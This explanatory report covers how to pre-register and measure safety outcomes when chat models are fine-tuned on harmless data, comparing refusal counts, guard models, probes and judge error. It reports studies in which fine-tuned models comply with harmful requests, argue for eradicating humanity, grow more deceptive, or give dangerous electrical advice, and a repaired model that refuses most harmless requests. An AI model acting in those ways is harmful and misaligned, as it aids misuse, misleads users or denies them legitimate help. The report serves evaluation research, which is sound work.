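# Pre-registering and Reporting Outcomes in Evaluations of Safety After Fine-Tuning

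## Why a safety check after fine-tuning needs an outcome chosen in advance

A large language model is a neural network that continues text, and what it writes depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To make a chat model, developers first pre-train it on a very large body of text, which teaches it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The pre-trained model writes fluently, but it will continue a question about robbing a bank much as it would continue one about baking bread. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers show the model examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and reward it for answers that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harmful requests. It largely teaches the model to refuse them, while the knowledge needed to answer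 mostly stays in the weights.

Fine-tuning is a further round of training that starts from the finished model and uses a smaller dataset, to suit the model to one job or one style. Each training example pairs a request with a wanted answer, and the procedure shifts the weights so that the wanted answers become more probable. In full fine-tuning every weight may move. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method that many teams now use, low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned model uses

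$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers for that matrix where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million. The saving is in computation and storage. It is no guarantee of a small change in behaviour.

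### What harmless training data can do

Benign fine-tuning is further training on data that contains no harmful content. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can undo part of a model's safety training. After one pass over Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, the share of harmful test requests whose answers received the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Safety degradation means this kind of worsening in safety behaviour, measured against the same model before fine-tuning.

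By late 2026 it is well established that benign fine-tuning can make chat models comply with more harmful requests, though the effect is less consistent than the first results suggested. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) covers 138 benign fine-tunes of eight chat models. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points. Compliance rose by at least this much in all 21 LoRA runs on Alpaca across the seven main models. Maths word problems and medical exam questions mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but the maths problems raised it by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. After 200 training steps on 1,600 Alpaca examples it answers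 with a numbered plan, while after the same amount of training on maths problems it still refuses.

Researchers have not settled why this happens. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness. Cao and colleagues found evidence against simple forgetting. They fitted a linear classifier to each original model's internal states, froze it, and found that it still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tunes, even though refusals had weakened. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B as it trained on Dolly, another everyday instruction set. The weights drifted steadily toward a direction they had obtained by training on harmful data. The safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during the fastest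 part of the drift, then dropped below 1 after the drift had slowed.

Someone has to measure a fine-tuned model's safety before release, even if the training data looks harmless and the training run was short.

### The before-and-after check

The basic evaluation is easy to describe. An evaluator puts the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning, with the same settings. A judge, meaning any automatic scorer of answers, labels each one. (A judge may be a guard, which is a classifier model that labels answers safe or unsafe, or a general language model with instructions.) The evaluator then subtracts one rate from the other:

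$$\text{change} = \text{share after fine-tuning} - \text{share before}.$$

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, ran 440 unsafe prompts through each model. They used a small language model, trained on human-labelled answers, to classify whether each answer gave the help requested. Cao and colleagues used 288 harmful requests and sorted the answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. On that set, a ten-percentage-point rise in compliance means the model gives the help requested in about 29 more cases.

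A readout is any single measure taken of a model in this way. The refusal rate is the share of answers to harmful requests in which the model declines. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests for which it gives the help asked for. Over-refusal, the opposite fault, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Changing the prompt set, the judge or the point at which training stopped produces another readout, often with a different value.

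Some of the variation is due to chance, through the seed, the number that sets the randomness of a training run. Fraser and colleagues found a case in which a small Llama model, trained on the same data with the same settings, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 on harmfulness depending on the seed. In Cao and colleagues' fine-tunes, harmful compliance differed across three seeds of the same model and dataset by a median of 5 points and a maximum of 26.

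### One fine-tune, five readouts

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chat model on its own customer-support transcripts and takes five readouts before and after. The figures are invented.

| Readout | Before | After | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 90% | 80% | worse |
| Harmful compliance on the same requests | 4% | 11% | worse |
| Answers to those requests that a guard flags as unsafe | 5% | 5% | no change |
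| Compliance with harmful requests disguised as fiction | 30% | 30% | no change |
| Abusive replies to rude customers | 8% | 2% | better |

The results in this table are unsurprising. Fine-tuning on polite, obliging support transcripts made the model more polite and obliging. Some of its new answers to harmful requests are too vague for the guard to flag. Before fine-tuning, the fiction trick already worked about as well as it could.

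If the team picks its headline after seeing the results, it can report that fine-tuning made the assistant safer, since abusive replies fell by three quarters; that safety was unchanged, according to a guard model; or that the assistant became less safe, since harmful compliance nearly tripled. All three statements are true, but a reader who sees only one can't tell that the team could have reported the other two.

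Even with a million prompts behind every row, the three headlines would remain, because the rows measure different things. A team that hopes to ship the model does not have to cheat to favor one of them. It will find honest-sounding reasons to treat the guard as the serious measure and the refusal rate as a crude one. If the guard's figure had gone up instead, the same team would probably have discounted it because guards make mistakes.

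Safety results for real fine-tuned models can change with the benchmark or the scoring conditions. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained a Llama model on maths problems and found it less harmful than the original on one benchmark and more harmful on another. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by safety under different scoring conditions. The three models whose rank varied most had all been fine-tuned for a specialist domain, and one finance model moved across nine positions.

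Researchers can easily underestimate how many choices they have. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant first number exerts on a later estimate. Vaccaro varied the model, the system prompt, the question, the treatment of outliers and a few other details, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ranged from strong human-like anchoring to strong anchoring in the opposite direction, so a researcher could have picked a version to support either conclusion, or to conclude that there was no effect. Safety evaluations have the same problem, because trying another configuration takes seconds and costs cents, and the discarded ones don't appear in the published paper. In a check after fine-tuning, the search can take even less time and money, because the model's answers are already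 saved and a researcher only has to run another judge on them.

### Deciding before looking

The remedy is for the team to name, before anyone sees the results, the row of the table that will decide the study's main claim. This readout is the primary outcome. The team also names secondary outcomes in advance, which can support or qualify the main claim but don't decide it. The broader readouts are all the measures of other aspects of safety, including both the secondary outcomes and any measures the team did not plan.

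If the company had named harmful compliance as its primary outcome in advance, its main finding would be that the model got worse. The company would still report the fall in abusive replies, which might matter a good deal to its staff, but could not present it as the main finding.

A word like "safety" is too vague to define an outcome. Medicine has the most developed rules for defining one. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, includes in an outcome the variable measured, the form in which it enters the analysis (such as change from baseline or final value), how individual results are combined, and when the measurement is taken. A team that names only "harmful compliance" has specified just the first of these. It could still choose whether to average over seeds or report the best one, and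 whether to test the model after one pass over the data or after five.

A confirmatory analysis is a test that the team fixed before seeing the data and then ran unchanged. An exploratory analysis is one that the team chose or changed after some relevant result was known. In *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) add that confirmatory data should at least differ from the data that suggested the hypothesis. So if the company notices the fall in abusive replies only when it reads the table, that finding is exploratory, and a significance test on the same data doesn't make it confirmatory. To confirm it, the company would have to state the claim, do new training runs, and test the resulting models on new prompts to see whether the fall recurs.

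Exploratory work is as worthwhile as planned work. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* notes that many important discoveries began as unexpected patterns, and that the purpose of registering is to show which analyses were planned and which were exploratory. A safety evaluation should include unplanned readouts, because one may be the first sign of a harm that nobody thought to look for.

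A pre-registration is a dated, unalterable statement of hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, made before the relevant data exist or before anyone has seen them. A team could hold itself to its plan somewhat with a private note, but a public, time-stamped record also lets outsiders compare the plan with the finished report.

The practice of registering outcomes in advance comes from clinical trials. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and the *CONSORT 2010 Statement* added a requirement to declare changes of outcome, because researchers often analysed outcomes that were not in their protocols and left out ones that were. Psychology adopted the practice after its replication crisis. Vaccaro recounts that in a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeat studies did. Psychologists blamed much of this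 on undisclosed choices about what to measure and how to analyse it, and many began to register their plans.

### A fixed claim can still rest on a bad measure

Pre-registration helps establish whether a team chose its claim before it saw the results, but not whether the chosen readout measures safety at all.

A guard's harmfulness rate can overstate how much fine-tuning has reduced a model's safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. The model learned to reply with a single letter, and checkpoints trained this way often did so even when the request was harmful. These replies gave no harmful help, but the guard labelled many of them unsafe. For the checkpoint with the best science score, the guard's harmfulness rate was 48.7%, against 27.0% before training. Some unknown part of that rise comes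 from the guard misclassifying single-letter replies. A team that had registered the guard's rate as its primary outcome would have followed its plan and still reported a large safety degradation that may not have happened. A guard can also overstate the rise when the model has not broken down in this way. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) registered their comparison in advance and still found, in *Lost in Refusal*, that their guard's labels showed a larger rise in unsafe Korean answers than human readers confirmed.

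Even if the company's count of abusive replies were accurate, with every label checked by hand, a headline based on it would still mislead if the team had chosen that outcome because it was the one that improved.

The main evidence that a readout is valid comes from having people label a sample of the answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and comparing their labels with the judge's. It is best to do this before registering, on answers from a trial fine-tune that won't count in the study's results. A team that first reads its model's answers after the plan is locked may find that it has committed to counting single-letter answers as harmful.

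## The measures available and why they disagree

Most measures use the same saved text, a model's answers to a list of harmful requests, but some score refusals, others dangerous content, and others whether the user got the help they wanted. On a typical chat model before fine-tuning, these measures nearly agree because the model either declines in a stock sentence or gives the help. Fine-tuning produces more answers in between, such as lectures, vague suggestions and single letters, and the measures disagree mainly about those.

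### Counting refusals

The cheapest measure is to search each answer for phrases from a fixed list, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and count any match as a refusal. This gives the same result every time but misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a widely used list of 31 phrases with people's labels on 200 answers from 32 models. Of the answers the list matched, 93.0% were refusals, but it found only 53 of the 94 refusals. Most of the 41 it missed declined indirectly. Punctuation can also cause misses. The pattern in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) used a straight apostrophe and skipped refusals that contained a curly one, until the researchers converted the curly apostrophes to straight ones.

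The limits of word matching matter more after fine-tuning than before it. Safety training gives a model a few stock refusals, which the word lists contain. Further training on someone else's prose changes how the model phrases its refusals, so a model that declines as often as before, but in new words, will seem to refuse less. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, chose a language model as judge because word matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models by an amount that depends on each model's style.

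A refusal classifier is a model that labels a whole answer as a refusal or not. The one released with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, is a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on 2,640 human-labelled request-and-answer pairs. On the 200 answers in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, it found 92.6% of the refusals and agreed with the human consensus about as well as the humans agreed with one another. Word lists work better on some material than on others. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of answers, while a classifier called WildGuard agreed with them on 96.3%.

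Classifiers and language-model judges tend to make the opposite mistake, labelling an answer a refusal when a person finds real help in it. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of the eight disagreements between a pair of judges and a human reader were of this kind. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which used a panel of three judges, all five disagreements were. In the largest check, reported in *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a judge had labelled refusals and found that 27.2% contained a substantive answer. A word list therefore tends to make a fine-tuned model look less safe than it is, while a refusal classifier may make it look safer than it is.

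### Judging the content

A guard model reads the request and the answer together and labels the answer safe or unsafe, usually with a hazard category. It does not assess whether the tested model declined. Many of these studies use Meta's Llama Guard 3, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained for this job. It counts a reply as safe if it only lectures the user on the law, or if it is vague or useless.

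An evaluator therefore can't obtain a refusal rate by subtracting the guard's unsafe rate from 100%. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, counted how often this would go wrong. They had 91,090 answers to harmful requests, each with a guard label and a check of its first 400 characters against a list of refusal phrases. The two scores disagreed on 9,653, about one answer in nine. In 8,917 of these the model used no refusal phrase, yet the guard found nothing unsafe. In the other 736 the model used a refusal phrase and the guard still flagged the answer. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful examples, so the proportions after benign fine-tuning may well differ, but similar answers turn up there too:

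| Answer | Refusal phrase | Llama Guard 3 | Help given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a request for data-stealing software and adds that it "is highly illegal and unethical" | no | safe | none | Lee and colleagues |
| Opens with "I can't fulfill that request", then gives tips on cleaning up after a killing | yes | unsafe | some | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |
| "FALSE", in reply to the same request about the killing | no | unsafe | none | Vishnubhotla and colleagues |

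Whether a defence appears to work can depend on the measure used. Lee and colleagues froze a block of a model's layers during the harmful training to test whether this would preserve its refusals. With or without the freeze, OLMo-2-13B used a refusal phrase for at most 2% of harmful requests. But the guard's unsafe rate was 89 to 95% without the freeze and 23 to 63% with it, depending on the seed. Across six models, 535 of 1,800 answers from the frozen versions contained no refusal phrase and passed the guard, and two thirds of these carried a legal or ethical warning. The freeze partly prevented harmful answers even though it did not preserve refusals. The guard's figure is therefore more informative for someone who cares about what a malicious user obtains.

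An evaluator can instruct a general language model to check for exactly the behaviour of interest, but those instructions become part of the outcome's definition. Cao and colleagues told their judge to count an answer as compliance if it attempts to fulfil the request, even partially or with disclaimers. The SORRY-Bench classifier's prompt counts only content that can directly assist with the request, and treats merely relevant content as safe. A half-useful answer about picking locks could be counted as harmful compliance in one study and as safe in the other.

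Evaluators often check a judge model by running a second one from a different model family. Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on whether an answer complied 98.7% of the time for the LoRA fine-tunes and 93.3% of the time for the full fine-tunes, whose answers were less fluent. High agreement shows that the instructions are clear enough for two models to apply in the same way. It is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since two models can make the same mistake, and Cao and colleagues had no human labels to check the judges against.

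### What human readers add

Every automatic judge is checked against human labels, and human labelling needs precautions too. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* includes a good example of a blinded human check. The researchers shuffled 100 answers and removed the model's name and the judges' verdicts, so the reader saw only the request, the answer, a rubric and four possible labels. But one of the researchers did all the labelling, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

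People who label the same answers sometimes disagree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, pairs of annotators agreed on between 89.7% and 95.3% of answers, and disagreed mostly over partial compliance. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, the panel of judges differed from the majority of the three human labellers on five answers, and the labellers had split two to one on each of them. The panel matched the labellers on all 39 answers they labelled unanimously. Some apparent judge errors therefore come from disagreement about what counts as a refusal. A written rule for partial answers can settle this, but an evaluator who writes the rule after seeing which answers are partial has one more way to choose the result.

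Nobody can read 90,000 answers, so people usually check a judge on a sample, as the Korean readers did for Nikkumbh and colleagues.

### Over-refusal and coherence

A low refusal rate on harmful requests can mean that a model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or that it has become less reluctant to answer in general. Measuring over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, helps to separate these explanations. The usual test is XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones (how to kill a Python process, for example) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

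Heimann and Jacob fine-tuned a small Qwen chat model on 2,000 maths problems, five times with different seeds. On average, its refusal rate fell from 95.5% to 81.0% for harmful requests and from 19.8% to 7.3% for harmless ones. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 percentage points, so most of the change was a general drop in refusals. This finding is useful to someone trying to repair the model, and users may be pleased that it now answers more harmless questions, but it also helps with more harmful requests than it did before fine-tuning.

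The reverse case is a model that refuses too much. One of the repairs that Lee and colleagues tried raised the refusal rate for harmful requests to 98%, but the repaired model also refused 66% of harmless ones. A team that measured only refusals of harmful requests would have missed this loss of usefulness.

The choice of scorer also affects measured over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) scored several versions of Google's Gemma model with both a word list and Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than the word list for the fine-tuned versions, but it gave a higher rate for the base model, which had never learned stock refusals (3.2% against 0.4%). Because the direction of the difference depended on the model, evaluators cannot assume that the two scorers differ by a fixed amount when comparing changes across them.

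All these readouts assume that the answer is readable text on the subject of the request. Coherence measures check the assumption. The most common is perplexity, which tells how surprising a text is to some reference language model. For an answer of $n$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the reference model gives to each token after the ones before it. Garbled text scores high. Lee and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as the reference and counted a refusal only if its perplexity was below 50. The measure has a blind spot, because a model stuck in a loop ("I cannot I cannot I cannot") produces very predictable text. They added a stricter check that at least 70% of an answer's three-word sequences be distinct.

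Counting incoherent answers as safe makes a broken model look safe, while dropping them means the rate describes only the answers that remain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) scored only coherent answers. In one model, Qwen3-8B, the share of coherent answers fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points after fine-tuning, so the rates before and after come from rather different sets of answers. Reporting the incoherent share separately avoids both problems.

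### Two judges and four benchmarks on the same models

Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied several of these measures to one large set of fine-tunes. They trained four chat models (Llama 1B and 8B, Qwen 4B and 8B) on each of five benign datasets: Alpaca, GSM8K maths problems, science questions with worked reasoning, ARC multiple-choice questions, and BoolQ true-or-false questions. With four LoRA settings and five passes over the data, this gave 400 checkpoints. Each checkpoint answered 1,840 unsafe prompts: 700 from BeaverTails-Eval, 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. They scored harmfulness with Llama Guard 3 and compliance with the SORRY-Bench classifier.

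Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the judges on the models trained on Alpaca, whose answers were mostly coherent. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness in all four models, because a model can respond to an unsafe prompt without saying anything unsafe. That gap alone would be harmless, but in the one-billion-parameter Llama the two measures often moved in opposite directions. From the first pass over the data to the fifth, harmfulness went down while compliance went up overall. A researcher using only the guard, which measures harmfulness, would conclude that longer training restores some safety, while one using only the compliance classifier would conclude that it keeps doing damage. The measures tracked each other better in the larger models, and they suspect that the small models' less coherent answers made the judges less reliable.

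The benchmarks gave conflicting results even with a single judge. After training on GSM8K, the eight-billion-parameter Llama was much less harmful than before on the SORRY-Bench prompts but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent. Both sets consist of unsafe requests, but SORRY-Bench spreads its 440 prompts evenly over 44 kinds of risk, while the BeaverTails-Intent prompts are ones that GPT-4o had classified as plainly harmful in intent. It is unknown why maths training affected the two results differently. Averaging hides this difference. For the checkpoint with the best maths score, harmfulness over all 1,840 prompts rose only slightly, from 5.1% to 6.9%.

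Some models had learned to answer in one character, such as the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose single-letter replies Llama Guard often labelled unsafe. Across that model's checkpoints, the harmfulness rate rose with perplexity, so the rate partly reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety. The error may not always be in the same direction. When the same model was fine-tuned on BoolQ to answer true or false, the checkpoint with the best score had a harmfulness rate of 5.2%, far below the original model's 27.0%. Llama Guard was trained on ordinary conversations, and a single letter in reply to a question about poisoning someone is probably unlike anything in its training data.

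Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity with every safety figure. They also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format the fine-tuned model uses, such as multiple-choice questions. The rewritten prompts are closer to how such a model would do harm in practice, but a before-and-after comparison would require testing the original model on them too.

A judge can also read different kinds of text before and after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues tested a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The original model finished its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests, and the judges read the final answer that followed. After training on everyday instructions, the model almost stopped reasoning, so the judges read an immediate reply. Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main results because a change in its compliance could no longer be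 treated as a change in refusal alone.

### Probes of internal activations

While a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these activations. It can be used to test whether a property, such as the harmfulness of the request, can be easily read from them. This doesn't require the model to write an answer or a judge to score one.

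The frozen classifiers that Cao and colleagues applied to their 138 fine-tunes were probes of this kind. The researchers placed them at two points: the last token of the request itself, and the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and hands the turn to the assistant. At the second point the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. For each point they measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests,

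$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation of the scores}},$$

and divided the fine-tuned model's value by the original's. A ratio of 1 means that fine-tuning left the separation alone.

At the end of the request, the ratio stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every fine-tune, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, the median ratio was 0.38 in fine-tunes where harmful compliance had risen by at least ten points and 0.87 in the others. A cut-off that separated harmful from harmless requests in the original model now missed a median of 39% of the harmful ones at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. The models that had become less safe still carried the information that a request was harmful at the end of the request, but less of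 it was detectable where the answer begins.

A refusal rate cannot distinguish a model that still recognizes harm but no longer refuses from one that has lost the concept of harm, and the two would need different repairs. Cao and colleagues therefore suggest reporting a probe alongside the refusal rate. Replacing the refusal rate with a probe would be a mistake, because a probe shows that information is available but the model may not use it. How well a probe separates harmful from harmless prompts is also weak evidence of how safe a model is, because Lee and colleagues found that models with no safety training separate them nearly as well as their safety-trained versions do. The probability that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was 0.91 to 0.94 without safety training and 0.95 to 0.98 with it.

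The reading at the end of the template follows behaviour within a model but not between models. Qwen3-32B kept a ratio of 0.57 to 0.76 in fine-tunes that raised harmful compliance by 11 to 20 points, while some Gemma fine-tunes that raised it by at most 8 points had ratios of 0.42 to 0.50. The probes' near-perfect scores are also partly due to the test set, which took harmful and harmless requests from different collections. On ordinary and harmful requests from collections new to the probes, the same probability was 0.83 to 0.96 in the original models.

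### Broad questions about values and intentions

Some damage doesn't show up in answers to harmful requests. Researchers who fine-tuned GPT-4o on only insecure code found that it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming and to argue for eradicating humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. The usual test asks the model open-ended, harmless questions, often just eight, many times each. A language model then scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence.

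In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of test on a Qwen model they had trained on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers to the eight broad questions jumped, but they saw no strong signal on StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests. A team that relied only on refusal tests would therefore have missed the misalignment. Their explanation is that emergent misalignment consists of harmful answers to harmless questions, and leaves the handling of harmful questions largely unchanged.

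The misalignment rate is a single number for a varied collection of faults. Domingues and colleagues tested how much it leaves out. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets, most of them harmful by design, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content, with about 400 test items for each. Since some behaviours were common before training and others rare, they expressed each change as a share of the room that was left for it to get worse:

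$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate after} - \text{rate before}}{1 - \text{rate before}}.$$

The single rate was a decent guide to the overall amount of change (a rank correlation of 0.84 with the average of the eight) but a poor guide to the kind of change. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical misalignment rates, the median pair differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with about 0.07 expected from sampling noise. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tunes on one set of faulty maths answers scored zero on the eight broad questions, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Deception was already frequent, so the rate itself rose by less. A starting rate of 60%, for example, would rise to about 72%. That is still a sizeable change in a model with a perfect score on the standard test. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences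 between individual fine-tunes may come from the seed.

The judge can also mistake other behaviour for emergent misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets about medicine, finance, customer support, cybersecurity and fiction, and the usual judge reported emergent misalignment. When they read the answers, they found that many showed something else. The fiction model answered a beginner's question about a solo scuba dive with a rambling story. Models trained to produce database queries or structured data replied to personal questions in those formats. Hao and Andrews also object to counting bad financial advice from a model that has only learned to give bad financial advice, because the model has not generalised.

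Hao and Andrews rewrote the judge's instructions to describe the training data and to count only a general shift in character, and the rates fell. However, a judge told how the model was trained can attribute a bad answer to that training and not count it. Some of the excluded answers may also belong in the count. The customer-support model told a user that it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. They attribute this to a small model's ignorance, which seems right if the aim is to measure whether training gave the model bad values. But the answer is as dangerous as a malicious one, which matters to a company deciding whether to release the model.

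A researcher on the original emergent-misalignment study replied that such errors matter little for showing that the effect exists, since a few clear examples are enough. They matter a great deal for comparing how much of the effect two models show, and a safety check after fine-tuning always involves that comparison.

### How judge error becomes a false change

The effect of judge error on such a comparison can be worked out exactly. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers. The judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes. The judge flags $Se \times p$ of all answers rightly. It also flags a fraction $1 - Sp$ of the harmless ones, which make up $1 - p$ of the total. The flagged rate is therefore

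$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

Suppose that fine-tuning adds no harm at all, and that 5% of answers are harmful before and after. The judge catches 90% of them both times. But the fine-tuned model writes in an unfamiliar style, and the judge's specificity drops from 0.98 to 0.92:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% | 0.90 × 5% = 4.5% |
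| Harmless answers that the judge flags | 0.02 × 95% = 1.9% | 0.08 × 95% = 7.6% |
| Flagged rate | 6.4% | 12.1% |

The measured harm has nearly doubled, but the entire increase comes from harmless answers scored as harmful. Adding more prompts would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

If the judge's errors had stayed the same, the comparison would have survived them. Subtracting the two flagged rates then gives

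$$q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}} = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 the factor is 0.88, so a true rise of ten points would appear as 8.8. An imperfect but stable judge understates a change. It doesn't invent one, and it doesn't reverse the direction unless it is worse than guessing. When the errors differ between the two models, two more terms appear on the right-hand side:

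$$(Se_{\text{after}} - Se_{\text{before}})\,p_{\text{after}} + (Sp_{\text{before}} - Sp_{\text{after}})(1 - p_{\text{after}}),$$

with the factor in front now using the judge's sensitivity and specificity before fine-tuning. Because harmful answers are rare in this example, the second term dominates. The six-point loss of specificity adds 5.7 points to the flagged rate, and a six-point loss of sensitivity would have removed only 0.3. For refusals of harmful requests, which are common, it is the other way round. If a model goes on refusing 90% of such requests, but a word list that used to recognise 95% of refusals now recognises 85%, the refusal rate will seem to fall by nine points.

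Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

For the fine-tuned model in the example, this gives (0.121 − 0.08) / 0.82 = 5%, the correct rate. With the specificity measured on the original model, 0.98, it gives 11.5%. A correction that uses old error rates hardly helps, yet the result looks more trustworthy than the raw figure because it has been corrected.

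Judges' errors do differ this much between real models. The mislabelled refusals in *The Alignment Veto* came largely from a small model that wrote long, hedged, off-topic answers. Correcting for them reduced the apparent loss from safety training in that model from 20.5% to 1.9%, but hardly changed the results for most other models. An agreement figure pooled over many models can hide such differences. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* used 200 human-labelled answers for 32 models, or about six per model, which is enough to choose a judge for the whole study but far too few to show whether that judge fails on a particular model. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* excluded degenerate and empty answers from its human check, although these are among the answers most likely to mislead a judge after fine-tuning.

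For a before-and-after check, people should therefore label answers from both the original and the fine-tuned model, and the evaluator should calculate the judge's error rates separately for each. The sample has to include answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged, so that the evaluator can estimate how much harm the judge missed. If the evaluator oversamples difficult answers, as *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* does, they need to reweight the error rates before using them in the formula.

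## Defining the primary outcome and locking the plan

Besides naming harmful compliance as the measure, an outcome definition needs enough detail that someone outside the team, given the weights, the prompts and the definition, would compute the same number as the team.

### The parts of the definition

The definition of the primary outcome first states whether the claim concerns one fine-tuned model or a way of training. A company about to release a single set of weights needs to evaluate those weights. If it retrains every month on new transcripts, it needs to evaluate the training recipe, which takes several runs with different seeds. In both cases, the team has to name in advance which checkpoint it will evaluate, such as the last one.

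The comparator is the same model before fine-tuning, run under the same conditions, including numerical precision, which is easy to overlook. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied 4-bit copies of chat models, which store each weight as one of sixteen values so that the model fits on a laptop or phone. Without any fine-tuning, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of a set of jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get round a model's refusals), while the original complied with 45.0%. If a team tested its original model at full precision and its fine-tuned model as a 4-bit copy, a drop of that size could hide an equal rise caused by training. Llama's chat template also inserts the current date, which changes the prompt text slightly each day, so Kaya fixed the date to keep the runs comparable.

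A model's name is not enough to identify it. Kaya reported part of each model's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that anyone can compute from the weight files and that changes if even one byte changes. A team can't compute the hash of a model on someone else's server, so it has to check which model actually answered. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) discarded 2,000 answers because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, the model under test.

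The plan should next give a fixed list of prompts and their languages. If the model will serve Spanish speakers, the team has to decide whether Spanish prompts count towards the primary outcome and with what weight. Someone should also read the prompts before the team commits to them. Gringras registered 500 questions as a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user believes, but later realised that they were factual questions about AI models, such as whether the model uses self-attention, and had to add a real sycophancy test in an addendum.

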